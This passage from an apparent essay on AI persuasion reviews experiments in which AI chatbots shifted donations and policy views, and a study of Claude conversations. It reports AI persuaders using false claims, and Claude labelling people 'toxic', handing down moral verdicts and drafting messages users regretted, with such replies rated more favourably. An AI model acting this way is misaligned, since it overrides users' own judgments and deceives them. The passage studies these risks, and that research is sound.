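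Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. Whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. These are correlations, so they can't show how a particular false claim affected a particular person. But they are a reason to be wary of any amplification that mainly supplies more information, because someone who receives 37 claims instead of 12 has more to think about but is no better able to check it.

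In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

These gifts don't show that the AI made anyone kinder. The researchers had told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and those facts alone could have led people who already cared about children to give more. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

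The effects on people's policy opinions faded too. Among people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

Outside the laboratory, many people ask an AI for its moral opinion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which this might distort users' own judgments. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and a version of Claude classified the conversations, though its ratings were usually close to those of human checkers.

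In conversations with a high potential for distorted value judgments, users asked Claude whether they had been wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic", declared actions right or wrong, and told users to leave. It seldom asked users what they thought was acceptable in a relationship. Nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, and few argued with it.

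Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but with 100 million conversations a day, even one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 severe cases a day. The risk of distortion was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 per cent had at least a moderate potential for it.

Sharma and colleagues did not detect any case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. Their method could find one only if the user came to regret it and said so in the same conversation. They did find such regret about actions, as when users sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". A user whose values had really changed would have no reason to complain, so the most complete distortions would be the hardest to find.

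In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate potential for distortion got positive ratings more often than average. An AI trained to earn such ratings might therefore learn to give moral verdicts.

What counts as a distortion depends on the standard. Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, which they think each person must discover for themselves. They warn that an AI risks disempowering people whenever it replaces their judgments with its own, however good its intentions. By that standard, talking Frank into caring about Dan might distort Frank's judgment as much as talking him out of his guilt.

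The researchers excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they think an AI shouldn't empower people to pursue harmful aims. This seems right, but it means they apply the standard of authenticity only to people whose values are already acceptable.

### Telling improvement from persuasion

A value isn't suspect just because a skilled persuader instilled it. British abolitionists used poems and pictures as well as arguments, and many people they persuaded became better for it. But the same skills would also serve a worse cause.

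An experimenter could check for this by having equally skilled persuaders argue for both sides. Suppose people begin at 50 on a scale of how much they care about strangers abroad. One group talks to an AI that argues for caring more and ends at 64, and another talks to an AI that argues for caring less and ends at 36. Where people end up then depends only on which AI they talked to, and neither group has learned what it would value on reflection. If the second group ends at 47 instead, the case for caring more is the more persuasive one. It may be more persuasive because it is right, but the mock juries show that one side can also have an advantage because it is easier to argue for.

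It would be better for each person to hear both sides, as in Dallas or in proposals to use AI debate for amplification. The experimenters could then correct every false claim either side made and see how much of the change in people's answers remained. People who went back to their old answers had been relying on false beliefs, while those who didn't might have new values, or might have kept the conclusion and forgotten where it came from.

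How long a change lasts is less reliable evidence of better values than it seems. The extra donations disappeared within months, so they probably didn't reflect a lasting change in what people cared about. But a lasting change can be for the worse, as when people become egoists after reading Carlsmith's imaginary novel. Good changes can also fade when someone goes home to friends who don't share them.

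We could also tell people exactly how they were persuaded and ask whether they still approve of the change. A man who learns that an AI wore him down with 37 claims, several of them false, may want to reconsider. This check catches persuasion that works only while it is hidden, but not persuasion so thorough that the person also approves of how it was done.

Suppose Frank hears one AI argue that he should care about Dan and another, equally able AI argue that he shouldn't. Someone corrects the AIs' mistakes and tells Frank how each tried to influence him. A year later, Dan asks Frank for $300. Frank now has his own car and nothing to gain from helping, but he gladly gives Dan the money. That would be good evidence that Frank's values had changed and that nobody had tricked him into changing them.
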